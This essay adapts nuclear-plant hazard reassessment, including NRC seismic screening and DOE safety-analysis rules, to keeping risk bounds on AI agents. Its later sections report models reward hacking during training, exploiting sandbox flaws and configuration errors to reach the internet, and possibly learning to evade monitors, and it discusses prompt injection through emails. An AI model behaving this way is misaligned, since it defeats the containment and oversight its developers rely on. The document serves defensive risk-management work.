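They then combine each new item with what they already know about the same topic. For topics that might be significant, a cumulative record lists the earlier findings and what the staff decided about each. This helps guard against overlooking a series of changes that are each too small to attract attention. The hypothetical company with the coding agent, for example, had a margin of 20 in its original bound on data theft. If it learned in one year of three developments that each tripled a different factor in the bound, any one alone would leave a margin of almost seven, but together they would raise the bound 27-fold and put it above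 the threshold.

Screening can start with a natural event that damages a plant or exceeds what it was designed to withstand, an observation such as a newly discovered fault, or a new method that could change a hazard estimate. The staff consider the information further if it meets four conditions.

| Condition | What it keeps out |
|---|---|
| The hazard may have increased enough to stop safety equipment from working | Changes that make no practical difference to the plant |
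| The informed technical community generally recognises the information | Claims with too little support to justify the staff's time |
| The staff can adequately determine the effect | Questions that need more than about three to six months of study |
| The NRC or an operator might have to do something about it | Information that would lead to no action |

The staff use judgement rather than detailed calculations to assess the first condition. If an item meets all four conditions, specialists assess its significance, still relying mostly on information they already have. Where they can, they estimate the effect on the plant's overall risk. Where they have no suitable model, or a detailed calculation seems unnecessary, they consider the likelihood of the event, the warning time, the plant's vulnerabilities and possible remedies, cliff-edge effects, and defence in depth.

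A cliff-edge effect is a sudden jump in harm after a small increase in a hazard. A five-metre flood wall keeps out water 4.7 or 4.9 metres deep, but at 5.1 metres the water reaches the equipment behind it. For that plant, an extra 20 centimetres could matter more than a doubling of the flood height at a site on a hill. Warning time matters because operators can close flood barriers before a hurricane arrives, but they cannot prepare for an earthquake in the same way. When assessing defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection, the staff also look at the balance between preventing an accident and limiting its effects.

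LIC-208 has no formula for weighing these factors, so two competent reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same facts. The staff compare each case with past decisions, and a manager can convene a committee of senior specialists to check the result. Both steps should reduce inconsistency.

If a finding has low safety significance, the staff record a short summary and the reasons for their conclusion. If it might be significant, they refer it to a programme with the power to act. An issue at one plant can go to the office responsible for that plant, and one that affects several plants can go to the Generic Issues Program. The receiving programme decides what to do and reports back, so the cumulative record shows the outcome. The reasons for judging a finding to be of low significance are the most useful part of the record for a later analyst, because a finding that was harmless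 when the plant had a large margin may matter once the margin has shrunk.

### Questions that take too long to answer

An issue that needs more than three to six months of study leaves the process and becomes a candidate for the NRC's research programme, where it competes with other priorities for funding. The staff can reconsider it once the research is finished. The time limit keeps the screening workload small, but it excludes findings because their effects are uncertain, even though those effects may be large.

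Under LIC-208, a plant's existing assessment can stay unchanged while a question is unresolved, and there is no deadline for an answer. The NRC can act quickly through other procedures if it sees an immediate safety problem, but a worrying finding may not be clear enough to count as one. An analyst could reduce the risk from such findings by assigning the unknown effect an unfavourable value during the research, as in a bounding analysis, and checking whether the bound is still acceptable.

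The requirement for general recognition has a similar drawback. It filters out much poor work, but it also excludes a researcher who is right before anyone else agrees.

### An earthquake revision and its effect on 96 reactors

Every US reactor must be able to withstand a specified level of shaking, called its safe-shutdown earthquake, and still shut down safely. In guidance from the 1990s, the NRC used a reference value of 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000, for the annual probability of stronger shaking at reactors in the central and eastern United States, based on 29 sites. Preliminary work by the US Geological Survey in 2004 suggested that the true value was 6 or 7 × 10⁻⁵. According to the NRC's *Issue 199*, the increase came mainly from better models of ground motion. A premise about the earthquakes had been wrong, though the reactors were as strong as before and the earthquakes were no more frequent.

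The NRC opened Generic Issue 199 in June 2005 and finished its screening analysis in December 2007. The staff decided that the issue needed fuller study but that the reactors could keep running, because the probability was still small in absolute terms and the plants had been built with substantial margins. The staff also expected most of the increase to be in rapid vibrations, which do less damage to buildings and equipment than slow ones.

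The fuller study, published in August 2010, covered all 96 reactors then operating in the region. For each one, the staff combined a hazard curve, which gives the frequency of shaking at each strength, with a fragility curve, which gives the chance that shaking of that strength will damage the reactor core. In simplified form,

seismic core damage frequency = Σ (yearly frequency of shaking at level i) × (chance of core damage at level i).

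The invented figures below show why the same change in hazard can matter at one plant and not at another.

| Shaking | Yearly frequency | Chance of core damage, weaker plant | Chance of core damage, stronger plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 10⁻³ | 0.001 | 0 |
| Strong | 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Extreme | 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The weaker plant has a core damage frequency of 8 × 10⁻⁶ per year and the stronger one 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. If a new model multiplies every shaking frequency by six, the weaker plant's figure rises by 4 × 10⁻⁵ and the stronger plant's by 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. If the cutoff for the increase is 10⁻⁵, only the weaker plant needs further work.

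In the NRC's study, the core damage frequency at some reactors changed by between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ per year, enough to justify a regulatory assessment. No reactor's total exceeded the NRC's objective of 10⁻⁴, so the staff saw no immediate concern. The fragility curves were the study's main weakness. Some operators had done only a reduced study of earthquakes, and for many of those plants the NRC had little information about how much shaking beyond the design level they could withstand. Because the NRC's study treated each plant as a single unit, it could show which plants might need strengthening, but not which equipment to strengthen.

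The NRC was still working out how to get this information when the Fukushima accident happened, and it made the issue part of its response. In March 2012 it asked every operator to recalculate the seismic hazard with current methods. If the new estimate exceeded the safe-shutdown earthquake, the operator had to do further work. At 34 sites, operators quickly checked the key equipment that protects the core while slower studies continued, and 15 plants needed modifications as a result. Eighteen sites had to submit full seismic risk assessments, due between March 2017 and December 2019. The quick checks let operators fix weak equipment years before anyone had a precise estimate of the risk.

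### The latest reassessment

A new ground-motion model for the region, NGA-East, appeared in December 2018. The NRC's *Seismic Activities Related to the Process for the Ongoing Assessment* describes how the staff use it to screen plants:

1. They compare the new estimate of shaking with the safe-shutdown earthquake at vibration frequencies of 1, 2.5, 5 and 10 cycles per second (Hz).
2. If the new estimate is higher at any of these, they compare it with the estimate made after Fukushima.
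3. If it is more than 10 per cent higher than that, they calculate the change in seismic core damage frequency at 1, 5, 10 and 100 Hz and take the average.
4. If the average increase is less than 10⁻⁵ per year, the screening is complete. If it is greater, they do a further risk analysis.

The order saves work because the staff calculate the change in risk only for plants where a simple comparison leaves some doubt. But the third step averages the increases at four frequencies, so it is less strict than a bounding analysis, which would use the highest of the four. Increases of 3 × 10⁻⁵ at one frequency and 10⁻⁶ at each of the other three would average about 8 × 10⁻⁶, and the plant would pass.

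The result of the 10 per cent test depends on what the staff compare the new estimate with. If they compared each new model with the one before it, eight successive increases of 9 per cent would all pass, although together they would roughly double the estimated shaking. The NRC avoids this by using the post-Fukushima results as a benchmark, which works as long as it keeps the same one. The last step has a related limitation because it tests only the increase in core damage frequency, so it allows a plant that starts close to the objective of 10⁻⁴ the same increase as one far below it.

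*Evaluation of Seismic Hazard and Risk Under the Process for Ongoing Assessment* (Vasavada and Munson, 2023) reports that the NRC staff had completed five evaluations by September 2023 and that every plant evaluated had screened out. The staff took each plant's fragility from its post-Fukushima risk assessment or, if it had none, from information gathered for other purposes. They expected to finish the remaining sites by mid-2024, but the NRC issued the last of the 13 site reports in September 2025, almost seven years after the model appeared.

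The staff's most recent summary of the whole process, *Process for the Ongoing Assessment of Natural Hazards Information Periodic Report* (Martinez Navedo, 2025), reports no need for regulatory action on any natural hazard since February 2024. It lists three events that the staff examined: extreme rain at the Perry plant, a storm surge from Hurricane Helene near the closed Crystal River 3 reactor, and a minor earthquake near Abilene, Texas. In each of the first two cases, either the design already covered the hazard or the site was high enough to escape it. The earthquake threatened no existing facility, but the staff added it to their safety review of a research reactor planned for Abilene.

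Martinez Navedo also describes a dispute between the NRC and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In April 2024 the auditors criticised the NRC for not using climate projections in its safety reviews and said that it had not fully developed the LIC-208 process. The NRC replied that its safety margins and layers of defence account for any plausible combination of present and future natural hazards during a plant's licensed life. This is a bounding claim that depends on the margins being large enough. The auditors' analysis doesn't refute it, since they did not account for each site's elevation or flood protection. But having margins doesn't show that they are large enough. The NRC could test the claim by comparing projected hazards with the actual margins at each plant, as its staff did for earthquakes.

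New information can also lower a hazard estimate. *Updated Mmax Distributions for Seismic Hazard Analyses of Nuclear Facilities* (Chandrasekhar, 2026), presented at a conference in April, added earthquakes since 2008 to the data behind the regional estimates of maximum magnitude. At three demonstration sites, the estimated hazard from rare, strong shaking generally fell slightly.

### What happens with a ten-year rule

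The US Department of Energy (DOE), which owns nuclear laboratories and weapons sites, has the kind of rule the NRC decided against. Its sites must review their natural hazard assessments at least every ten years for significant changes in data, criteria or methods. DOE's *Report on the Implementation of Periodic Natural Phenomena Hazards Assessment Reviews* (2015) draws on questionnaires from 12 sites and follow-up interviews at five.

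Most sites said that their last review had shown a need to update an assessment or do a new one, most often for earthquakes, followed by wind and floods. This is decent evidence that reviews on fixed dates find things that need attention, but it also means that some assessments had probably been out of date for years. The sites used very different procedures, and most lacked the specialists to do the work themselves. They also asked for better guidance on what counted as a "significant" change.

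Under the guidance's criteria, reviewers had to consider whether new data, models or methods were likely to alter the main inputs to a hazard calculation, and by how much the results might change. Kammerer, Coppersmith and colleagues (2017), in *Development and Application of the Seismic Hazard Periodic Reevaluation Methodology*, found that the relevant documents agreed on such criteria but that none gave a step-by-step method for deciding whether to update a seismic analysis. The criteria also covered only the hazard, not how much shaking a building could withstand.

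Kammerer and several co-authors helped develop a seven-part method for Idaho National Laboratory. The first four parts cover new information, changes to the hazard model, the technical reasons behind the old model, and changes in the results. The other three compare the new hazard with the building's design and, if necessary, with its estimated risk. Reviewers begin with a small new hazard study because they cannot otherwise tell how much the results might change.

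At a fuel manufacturing building and a research reactor in Idaho, there was enough new information to warrant a new model, and the technical basis of the old analysis was no longer viable. The estimated hazard had increased in some cases and decreased in others. But after the reviewers had examined two small exceptions, the shaking the buildings were designed for still met or slightly exceeded what was needed under the new estimates, so no update was required under the method. The old analysis remained the baseline for the next review, and Kammerer and colleagues warned against using the small study for design or safety assessments.

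That decision is defensible for the buildings, but it leaves the official analysis resting on reasons that its own reviewers rejected. The reason for thinking the buildings safe is now the comparison in the small study. Anyone who reads only the official analysis could assume its premises are sound and reuse them for a weaker building. The reviewers also had trouble with the phrase "design ground motion", because its value changed from one report to the next even though the buildings stayed the same. They recommended separate names for the shaking used in the original design, the current licence and later reassessments. An AI developer could have the same problem if it used one name for a limit it had tested, a limit in its policy and a revised estimate.

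### When an operator changes the plant

LIC-208 and the ten-year reviews deal with new information about the outside world. *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), determines whether a reactor operator needs the NRC's approval before changing the plant itself. It applies to changes in the plant or its procedures, and to tests that the plant's safety analysis does not describe.

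The operator must get a licence amendment before making a change that would do any of the following:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already in the safety analysis, or in its consequences
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an equipment malfunction already in the analysis, or in its consequences
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result
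- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- depart from the method of evaluation used in the safety analysis.

If none of these applies, and the change doesn't require new technical specifications in the licence, the operator can make the change without NRC approval. It must keep a written evaluation explaining why it didn't need approval and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. The NRC can therefore concentrate on the changes most likely to matter, but it relies on the operator to recognise them.

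The last item on the list prevents an operator from making a change look acceptable by switching to a more favourable calculation. The operator can alter part of an approved method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and can adopt a different method only if the NRC has approved it for the intended use.

"Minimal" is harder to define. When the NRC revised the rule in 1999, its staff proposed that an increase in consequences would be minimal if it used up no more than 10 per cent of the gap between the current calculated value and the regulatory limit, subject to another guideline. An advisory committee told the NRC that the choice of 10 per cent lacked sufficient justification, and also raised the issue of managing incremental changes. Under the 10 per cent test, a series of changes could use up most of the gap without any request for approval, although the calculated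 value would never reach the limit. If each change uses 10 per cent of the remaining gap, seven changes use more than half of the original gap, and ten use about 65 per cent.

The NRC proposed loosening the rule in July 2026. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), operators could use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is no more than minimal. They could also change some methods without NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for checking their models and the uncertainty in them. Power Magazine links the wider proposal to a presidential order to replace qualitative safety tests with definite, data-backed thresholds. A numerical test would be more consistent than a judgement about what counts as "minimal". But a risk model covers only the failures included in it, so the separate question about new types of accident would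 become more important.

### When the safety analysis itself may be wrong

DOE has a stricter procedure for when a contractor discovers that an existing analysis for a nuclear facility may be inadequate, including when it "may not be bounding". Under the regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process*, the contractor must first put or keep the facility in a safe condition until the situation has been evaluated. It must notify DOE, determine whether the problem counts as an unreviewed safety question, and promptly report the result. It must also submit its safety evaluation before lifting any restrictions.

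An unreviewed safety question exists if an accident could be more likely or more severe than the safety analysis found, if a new type of accident is possible, or if the analysis may be inadequate. A proposed change needs DOE's approval if it could increase risk, whereas the NRC's rule allows a minimal increase without approval.

DOE's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022) gives examples of changes that are easy to miss. Workers might reroute a drinking-water pipe above the control centre for safety-related motors. The pipe has no safety function, but a leak could disable equipment that does. If workers modify a facility in stages, reviewers also have to consider its condition at each stage, because an intermediate stage can be unsafe even when the start and end are safe. Similarly, a software migration could be unsafe partway through if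 an AI agent temporarily had both its old permissions and its new ones.

The four procedures differ most in what happens before anyone knows the answer.

| Procedure | What starts it | Who assesses first | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIC-208 | New information about a natural hazard | NRC staff | The plant normally keeps running |
| DOE's ten-year review | A date | The site, often with outside experts | The old assessment stays in use |
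| The NRC's rule on plant changes | A change the operator wants to make | The operator | The change waits |
| DOE's rule on inadequate analyses | A sign that the safety analysis may be wrong | The contractor | The facility stays in a safe condition, with restrictions if needed |

Restricting dozens of reactors whenever a seismologist published a new model would be impractical, especially when many such models turn out to make little difference. A specific reason to doubt a facility's own safety analysis is stronger evidence, and it concerns the argument that justified operating the facility. Cases like Generic Issue 199 are difficult because the new science also gives reason to doubt existing analyses. In that case, the NRC let the plants run because it could cite safety margins that did not depend on the old hazard estimate.

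### What carries over to AI

LIC-208 does not cover man-made hazards. The NRC's public overview, *Process for the Ongoing Assessment of Natural Hazard Information (POANHI)*, explains that knowledge about natural hazards usually changes gradually, while man-made hazards change through discrete, well-defined events at particular sites, such as the construction of a pipeline near a plant. The NRC considers its other rules sufficient for those events.

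AI deployments involve both kinds of change. A new tool or permission is a discrete event that the operator can evaluate in advance, much as a reactor operator evaluates a new pump. The NRC's restriction on changing methods would also be useful, since a developer can make a model look safer by switching to an easier test. But knowledge about what models can do and how attackers manipulate them builds up over time, often outside the company, so a cumulative record like the NRC's suits it better. A supplier's update can combine both kinds of change, because it is a discrete event that can reach thousands of deployments on the same day, but its effects may take months to discover.

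The calculation behind the seismic screening is harder to transfer to AI agents. The NRC can multiply the frequency of an earthquake by the chance that it damages a plant because earthquakes don't respond to a plant's weaknesses, as attackers do to an agent's. Suppose that each year attackers try one attack on a company's agent 100 times and another attack once. The first works 1 time in 1,000 and the second 1 time in 10, so the expected number of successes is 0.2 a year. If the attackers learn which attack works better and use it for all 101 attempts, the expected number rises about fiftyfold, to about 10, even though the agent hasn't changed. The NRC can also publish its seismic reports without making an earthquake more likely, but a developer that published every attack it had judged unimportant would be giving attackers a list of things it had not fixed.

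The NRC also had estimates of how much shaking each plant could withstand. These were incomplete, but the staff could combine them with a new earthquake model because the walls and pumps had stayed largely the same. An AI developer's test results may no longer apply after the next model update. Attacks also cannot be ranked on a single scale of strength, as shaking can. A building that survives strong shaking will normally survive weaker shaking of the same kind, but an agent that resists a sophisticated attack may still follow a crude one. Tests of an agent therefore support a bound only for the kinds of attack the testers tried, or for attacks that someone has good reason to think are no more effective.

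Some of the NRC's screening conditions would also need to change for AI. It is reasonable to require that experts generally recognize a claim about an ancient fault, which may take years to check. But a company can often test a claimed attack on its agent in an afternoon, so it has little reason to wait for experts to agree. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the report may have left out details that the attack depends on.

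A limit of three to six months would also be far too long for many AI deployments. Codex gained internet access 18 days after its release, so a three-month study of the offline version would have described a product that many users no longer had. But temporary restrictions are often easier to impose on an AI system than on a reactor. A company that doubts its analysis can usually disconnect an agent from the network within minutes and reconnect it later. A developer that has released a model's weights publicly cannot do this, because it does not control the copies.

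## Deciding whether to keep, loosen, restrict or recompute

When new evidence casts doubt on its risk bound, a company can keep the bound, loosen it by a factor it can defend, disconnect the agent, or recompute the bound.

The company can keep the bound if the new evidence is consistent with the bound's assumptions. Its bound on data theft assumes that the agent follows at most 1 hostile instruction in 20, so a new attack that works 1 time in 30 changes the best guess but not the bound. However, the testers must have tried the attack often enough to be confident that its true success rate is below 1 in 20. One success in 30 tries leaves a 95 per cent upper bound of about 15 per cent on that rate, while 20 successes in 600 tries give just under 5 per cent.

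Suppose instead the testers can show that the attack works at most 1 time in 10. If the other ceilings don't depend on this one, the company can double the bound. A defensible factor is an upper limit on how much the change could have raised the risk. If only the mix of tasks has changed, the ratio of new task shares to old is one such factor.

A restriction brings the deployment back to conditions the bound covers. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, point out that an operator can sometimes restrict a system's use instead of retraining its model. One of their examples is a speech recogniser whose safety argument assumes adult voices. If children began to use it, the operator could limit it to adults until a suitable version was ready. Developers can also return to an earlier version of the model. In February 2026 Anthropic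 discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the assigned task), and resumed training from a version saved before the model learned to do this.

A restriction works only if it makes the failed premise true again. For instance, switching off internet access does not remove a hostile instruction that the agent has already saved in its memory.

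Recomputation takes the most work, but it is the only one of the four that can replace a missing argument.

### A decision procedure

No standard prescribes the whole sequence below, but each step has a precedent in nuclear safety, aviation, software testing or AI development.

1. Decide what happens in the meantime. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a rule for top-priority alerts about its models. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity.
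2. List every premise the evidence affects, and every ceiling that uses one of those premises. Picardi and colleagues call this impact assessment and want a written record of the reasoning.
3. Check for the conditions that force recomputation, described below. The US Department of Energy similarly requires an evaluation when a nuclear facility's safety analysis may be inadequate.
4. If every ceiling still holds, keep the bound and record why, as NRC staff do for findings of low significance.
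5. If a ceiling has risen, multiply the last fully analysed bound by every factor accepted since then. Denney and Pai also measure changes in risk against the approved baseline.
6. If the result exceeds the threshold, restrict the deployment or gather more evidence. In one of their strategies, Haensel and colleagues run more tests only when the estimated risk passes its limit.

### When an adjustment is not enough

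Analysts can often loosen a bound that rests on several layers of defense, but they usually have to rebuild one that rests on a single layer. Loosening a bound means multiplying it by a known factor, and an analyst has no such factor if a premise the whole argument depends on turns out to be false. Anthropic concluded that its cybersecurity evaluations had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. If an analyst had credited that layer with reducing the risk a thousandfold, losing it would raise the bound a thousandfold and leave no argument for safety. Three layers that each let through at most 1 attempt in 10, even when the others have failed, would give the same initial protection, but losing one would raise the bound only tenfold, and the other two would still support it.

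A new route to harm adds to the risk instead of multiplying it. Suppose the bound on all known routes is 10⁻⁴ and testers discover another. If they can show that it contributes at most 5 × 10⁻⁴, the new bound is 6 × 10⁻⁴. Until they have studied the new route, no multiple of the old bound is sure to cover it, because the old analysis contains no information about it. OpenAI had this problem with the internal long-task model whose failures its evaluations had missed. Before restoring limited access, it added new tests and monitoring, improved the model's alignment, and gave users more control.

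An environment with no past exposure, such as the company's first email tasks, has no finite factor. Haensel and colleagues' formula gives an untested situation a failure probability of one half. If such situations made up 1 per cent of use, they would add 5 in 1,000 to the estimated failure rate, based only on the starting assumption. The developer's own research clusters can also be a new environment. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But a bound for those products would not have covered the research environment where the attack began. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not have completed their safety training.

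A test has saturated when the model's score can go no higher. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known software flaws. A successor twice as capable would also score 100 per cent, so an analyst who scaled the risk with the score would report no change. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the older flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed ones. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the new test can at least distinguish the two. But scores on the two tests can't be converted into each other, so the analyst has to derive the ceiling on risk again from the new results.

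An error in the method casts doubt on every result the method produced. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the summer's incidents revealed. Any ceiling that relied on a clean audit is now less certain, even if it concerns a different hazard. Nobody knows how many other problems the audits missed. Anthropic has added tests that target the behaviour in the incidents, and OpenAI built a test from the Hugging Face attack. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to compromise the surrounding infrastructure in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. Such tests help show whether the same failure would recur, but they are weaker evidence about other failures the old audits might have missed.

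A bound also needs to be recomputed when accumulated changes have used up the margin. This is easy to overlook because each change may have had a defensible factor.

### A deployment worked through

Suppose the hypothetical company also wants to bound the risk of a less serious hazard, its agent corrupting a user's files. It will accept this in at most 1 task in 1,000. The agent has completed 30,000 tasks without corrupting any files, which gives a bound of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the company's limit. Only 300 of those tasks, or 1 per cent, used the internet, and the company wants to raise that share to 20 per cent.

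The change multiplies the bound by 20, to 2 × 10⁻³, which exceeds the threshold. If the company caps internet tasks at 10 per cent of the mix, the bound rises only tenfold, to 10⁻³, which equals the threshold. The deployment then passes, but with no room for any further increase in risk. This response combines a restriction with a loosened bound, because the capped mix still has ten times the old share of internet tasks.

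| Internet share of new tasks | Clean internet tasks on record | Bound per task | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 300 | 10⁻⁴ | 10 |
| 20 per cent | 300 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 0.5 |
| 10 per cent | 300 | 10⁻³ | 1 |
| 5 per cent | 300 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 |
| 20 per cent | 600 | 10⁻³ | 1 |
| 10 per cent | 600 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 |

Another 300 clean internet tests would tighten the bound as much as halving the internet share. The company could start with the cap and relax it as clean results come in.

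The risk bound now assumes that the cap holds, so somebody has to monitor it. Suppose the agent handles 8,000 tasks in a month, 800 of them with internet access. If the number of other tasks falls from 7,200 to 3,200 the next month, the share with internet access rises from 10 to 20 per cent. The deployment has then broken its cap, even though the number of internet tasks hasn't changed. The software that enforces the cap therefore has to track the share as well as the number of internet tasks.

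### Small changes that add up

Suppose that the company leaves internet access at 1 per cent and makes a series of smaller changes, such as allowing longer tasks or adding a tool. An analyst shows that each change multiplies the risk by at most 1.5. Each change alone would leave a margin of 6.7, so each passes its own review.

| Changes so far | Combined factor | Bound per task | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
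| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 1.14 × 10⁻³ | 0.9 |

The sixth change crosses the threshold, although it is no riskier than the first. A reviewer who compares each change with the original margin of ten would approve all six.

Denney and Pai suggest plotting the ratio of current to approved risk over time and fitting a trend line, whose slope shows how fast the risk is changing. If the company makes one such change every two months, it can expect to use up the margin at the end of the first year. It could schedule a recomputation for the eighth month, while it still has a margin of two.

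When the combined factor passes ten, the actual risk may still be acceptable. If each change really raised the risk by a factor of 1.2, the six together raised it only threefold. A fresh analysis could show this and restore much of the margin.

The combined factor can also be too low, because changes can interact. Suppose the third change lets the agent read customers' emails and the fifth lets it run commands outside its project folder. This ability adds little danger if the agent reads only trusted text. But once it reads emails, a stranger can send it an instruction to delete files. A factor of 1.5 for the fifth change is valid only if the analyst worked it out for an agent that already reads emails.

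### Reassessing only the part that changed

A full recomputation may repeat a lot of work that the change did not affect. Picardi and colleagues want to avoid this when developers retrain a machine-learning component. They had earlier helped develop AMLAS, a six-stage method for building a safety case for such a component, from defining the scope of the assessment to deployment. Current practice is to repeat the whole process after retraining, because even a small change in the training data can affect a model unpredictably.

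Picardi and colleagues propose transfer assurance, in which the developer keeps some parts of the safety case and reassesses the others. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which engineers freeze some layers of a neural network and retrain the rest on new data. The developer first sets up monitors for the conditions that the safety case assumes, and uses change-impact analysis to determine which parts need new work. When a monitor raises an alarm, or the developer wants to change the model, Picardi and colleagues expect people who understand the argument, not software, to assess the effect and choose a response.

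Suppose engineers teach an object detector to recognise electric scooters. They have to justify the new images and labels and check the retrained layers. They may be able to reuse the evidence about the old images and the frozen layers, which could save months of data collection and expert review. But Picardi and colleagues present the process without testing it, so these savings are still hypothetical. They say they do not yet have a strategy for the partial assurance of models that learn incrementally, and they offer no guidance on when to gather more data, label new subclasses or narrow the system's permitted use.

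Hidden dependencies are the main danger in partial reassessment. The frozen layers feed into the retrained ones, so the detector may respond differently to objects it already knew. For example, it might have missed 10 pedestrians in 10,000 before retraining and 50 afterwards, because it now mistakes 40 of them for scooters. Tests on scooters alone could still give excellent results. Rerunning all the old tests would reveal the problem, and this takes little work because the images and labels already exist. Partial reassessment should therefore reduce the work of collecting data and writing arguments, but still include all the old tests.

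These dependencies are harder to trace in an AI agent, especially when a supplier updates the model and its customers don't know what changed. A new model can affect the company's ceiling on escapes from the container even if the container's software stays the same, because a more capable model may find a flaw that its predecessor could not. OpenAI's models, for example, escaped a sealed test environment by using a previously unknown flaw. An assessor who retested only the agent's response to hostile instructions would miss this change in the risk of escape.

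### How often to recompute

Frequent reviews can become shallow. Reviewers with 40 hours can spend two hours on each of 20 alerts, but only six minutes on each of 400. People who see many false alarms also learn to dismiss real ones, which is known as alarm fatigue. If only 2 alerts in 100 are genuine, a reviewer who dismisses everything is right 98 per cent of the time.

Anthropic had a similar problem with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in simulated environments and receives rewards. By spring 2026 it was producing new environments faster than it could vet them. Automated checks flagged suspect ones, but a person had to decide each case, and Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed flags as false positives. As a result, flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

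In April Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. A freeze gives reviewers time to catch up because no new cases arrive. The share flagged also indicates how many faulty environments can accumulate when reviews fall behind.

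The company with the file-corruption bound could avoid both problems by matching the depth of each review to the remaining margin. It might only log changes with a factor of up to 1.5, and recompute once the combined factor passes five. It would then do one full analysis for every four such changes, and would still have a margin of about two during the analysis. The threshold of five is a judgement, and the company should recompute sooner for a catastrophic hazard or a system whose changes are likely to interact. Any of the other conditions for recomputation should trigger an analysis immediately, however large the margin appears.

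### While the bound is in doubt

Suppose the company discovers that internet tasks have already reached 20 per cent of the mix, and that a new analysis will take two weeks. The agent will complete about 4,000 tasks in that time. At the interim bound of 2 × 10⁻³, this could mean up to eight corrupted files, compared with 0.4 at the old bound. If the company has backups, it may reasonably keep the agent running. It should be much less willing to do so if the hazard is theft of customer data, which it cannot undo.

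OpenAI's 30-minute rule places the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. It can work only as well as the monitoring that raises the alerts. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model use it covers. The rule requires a conclusive answer within half an hour, which may be impossible for a subtle problem. Staff would then have to pause the work, even if it later proved harmless.

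If a company keeps a deployment running while its risk bound is in doubt, it should set a date when permission to do so expires. Otherwise, if the analysis is delayed, the temporary exception can become normal practice.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI suspended in 2026

Both companies suspended some of their work after the incidents of summer 2026, in which their models reached systems outside their test environments. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

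| Suspended activity | Conditions for resuming | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: internal cybersecurity evaluations | Live blocking, stronger isolation for high-risk tests and a search of recent transcripts | Resumed after a brief pause |
| Anthropic: external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | New practices for outside partners | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | A live monitor adapted for training | Mostly resumed after several weeks |
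| OpenAI: research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Individual clearance of each workload | Resumed in stages, with many still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI: RL training of its latest models intended for release | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | New safety and security requirements | Restarted on 28 August |

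Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it paused the training to give itself time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The new monitor blocks a model's attempt to break out of a test before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent internal evaluations and found faulty sandbox settings that models had exploited, though none had led to outside systems being compromised. It was still fixing these faults when it announced that the evaluations were running again. It had therefore resumed them before it could fully rely on the sandboxes to contain its models, and was depending partly on the new defences.

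Anthropic tried to make the premise true again for outside partners and to add further protection. It asks them to run cybersecurity evaluations without internet access by default, and to verify before each evaluation that access is off. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, and to monitor every run live. Partners should confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around the rules.

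Anthropic modified the monitor for use in training, because a model that receives lower rewards whenever the monitor catches it may learn to evade the monitor instead of learning to behave. Some high-risk environments remained paused until staff could review them manually, and others until an updated monitor was ready.

OpenAI made its conditions for resuming stricter during its suspension. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities and began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, not only during RL training and evaluations. Before restarting its largest run, OpenAI used smaller ones to assess the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. The smaller runs limited the possible harm while OpenAI gathered evidence, but a small run may not reveal behaviour that appears only with more training.

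About three weeks after restarting the large run, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. A research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had designed its August controls so that no single compromised workload or service could open a path to the internet, but on 18 August it had only started to implement its new requirements. The September incident suggests that the controls either had a gap or did not yet cover that model.

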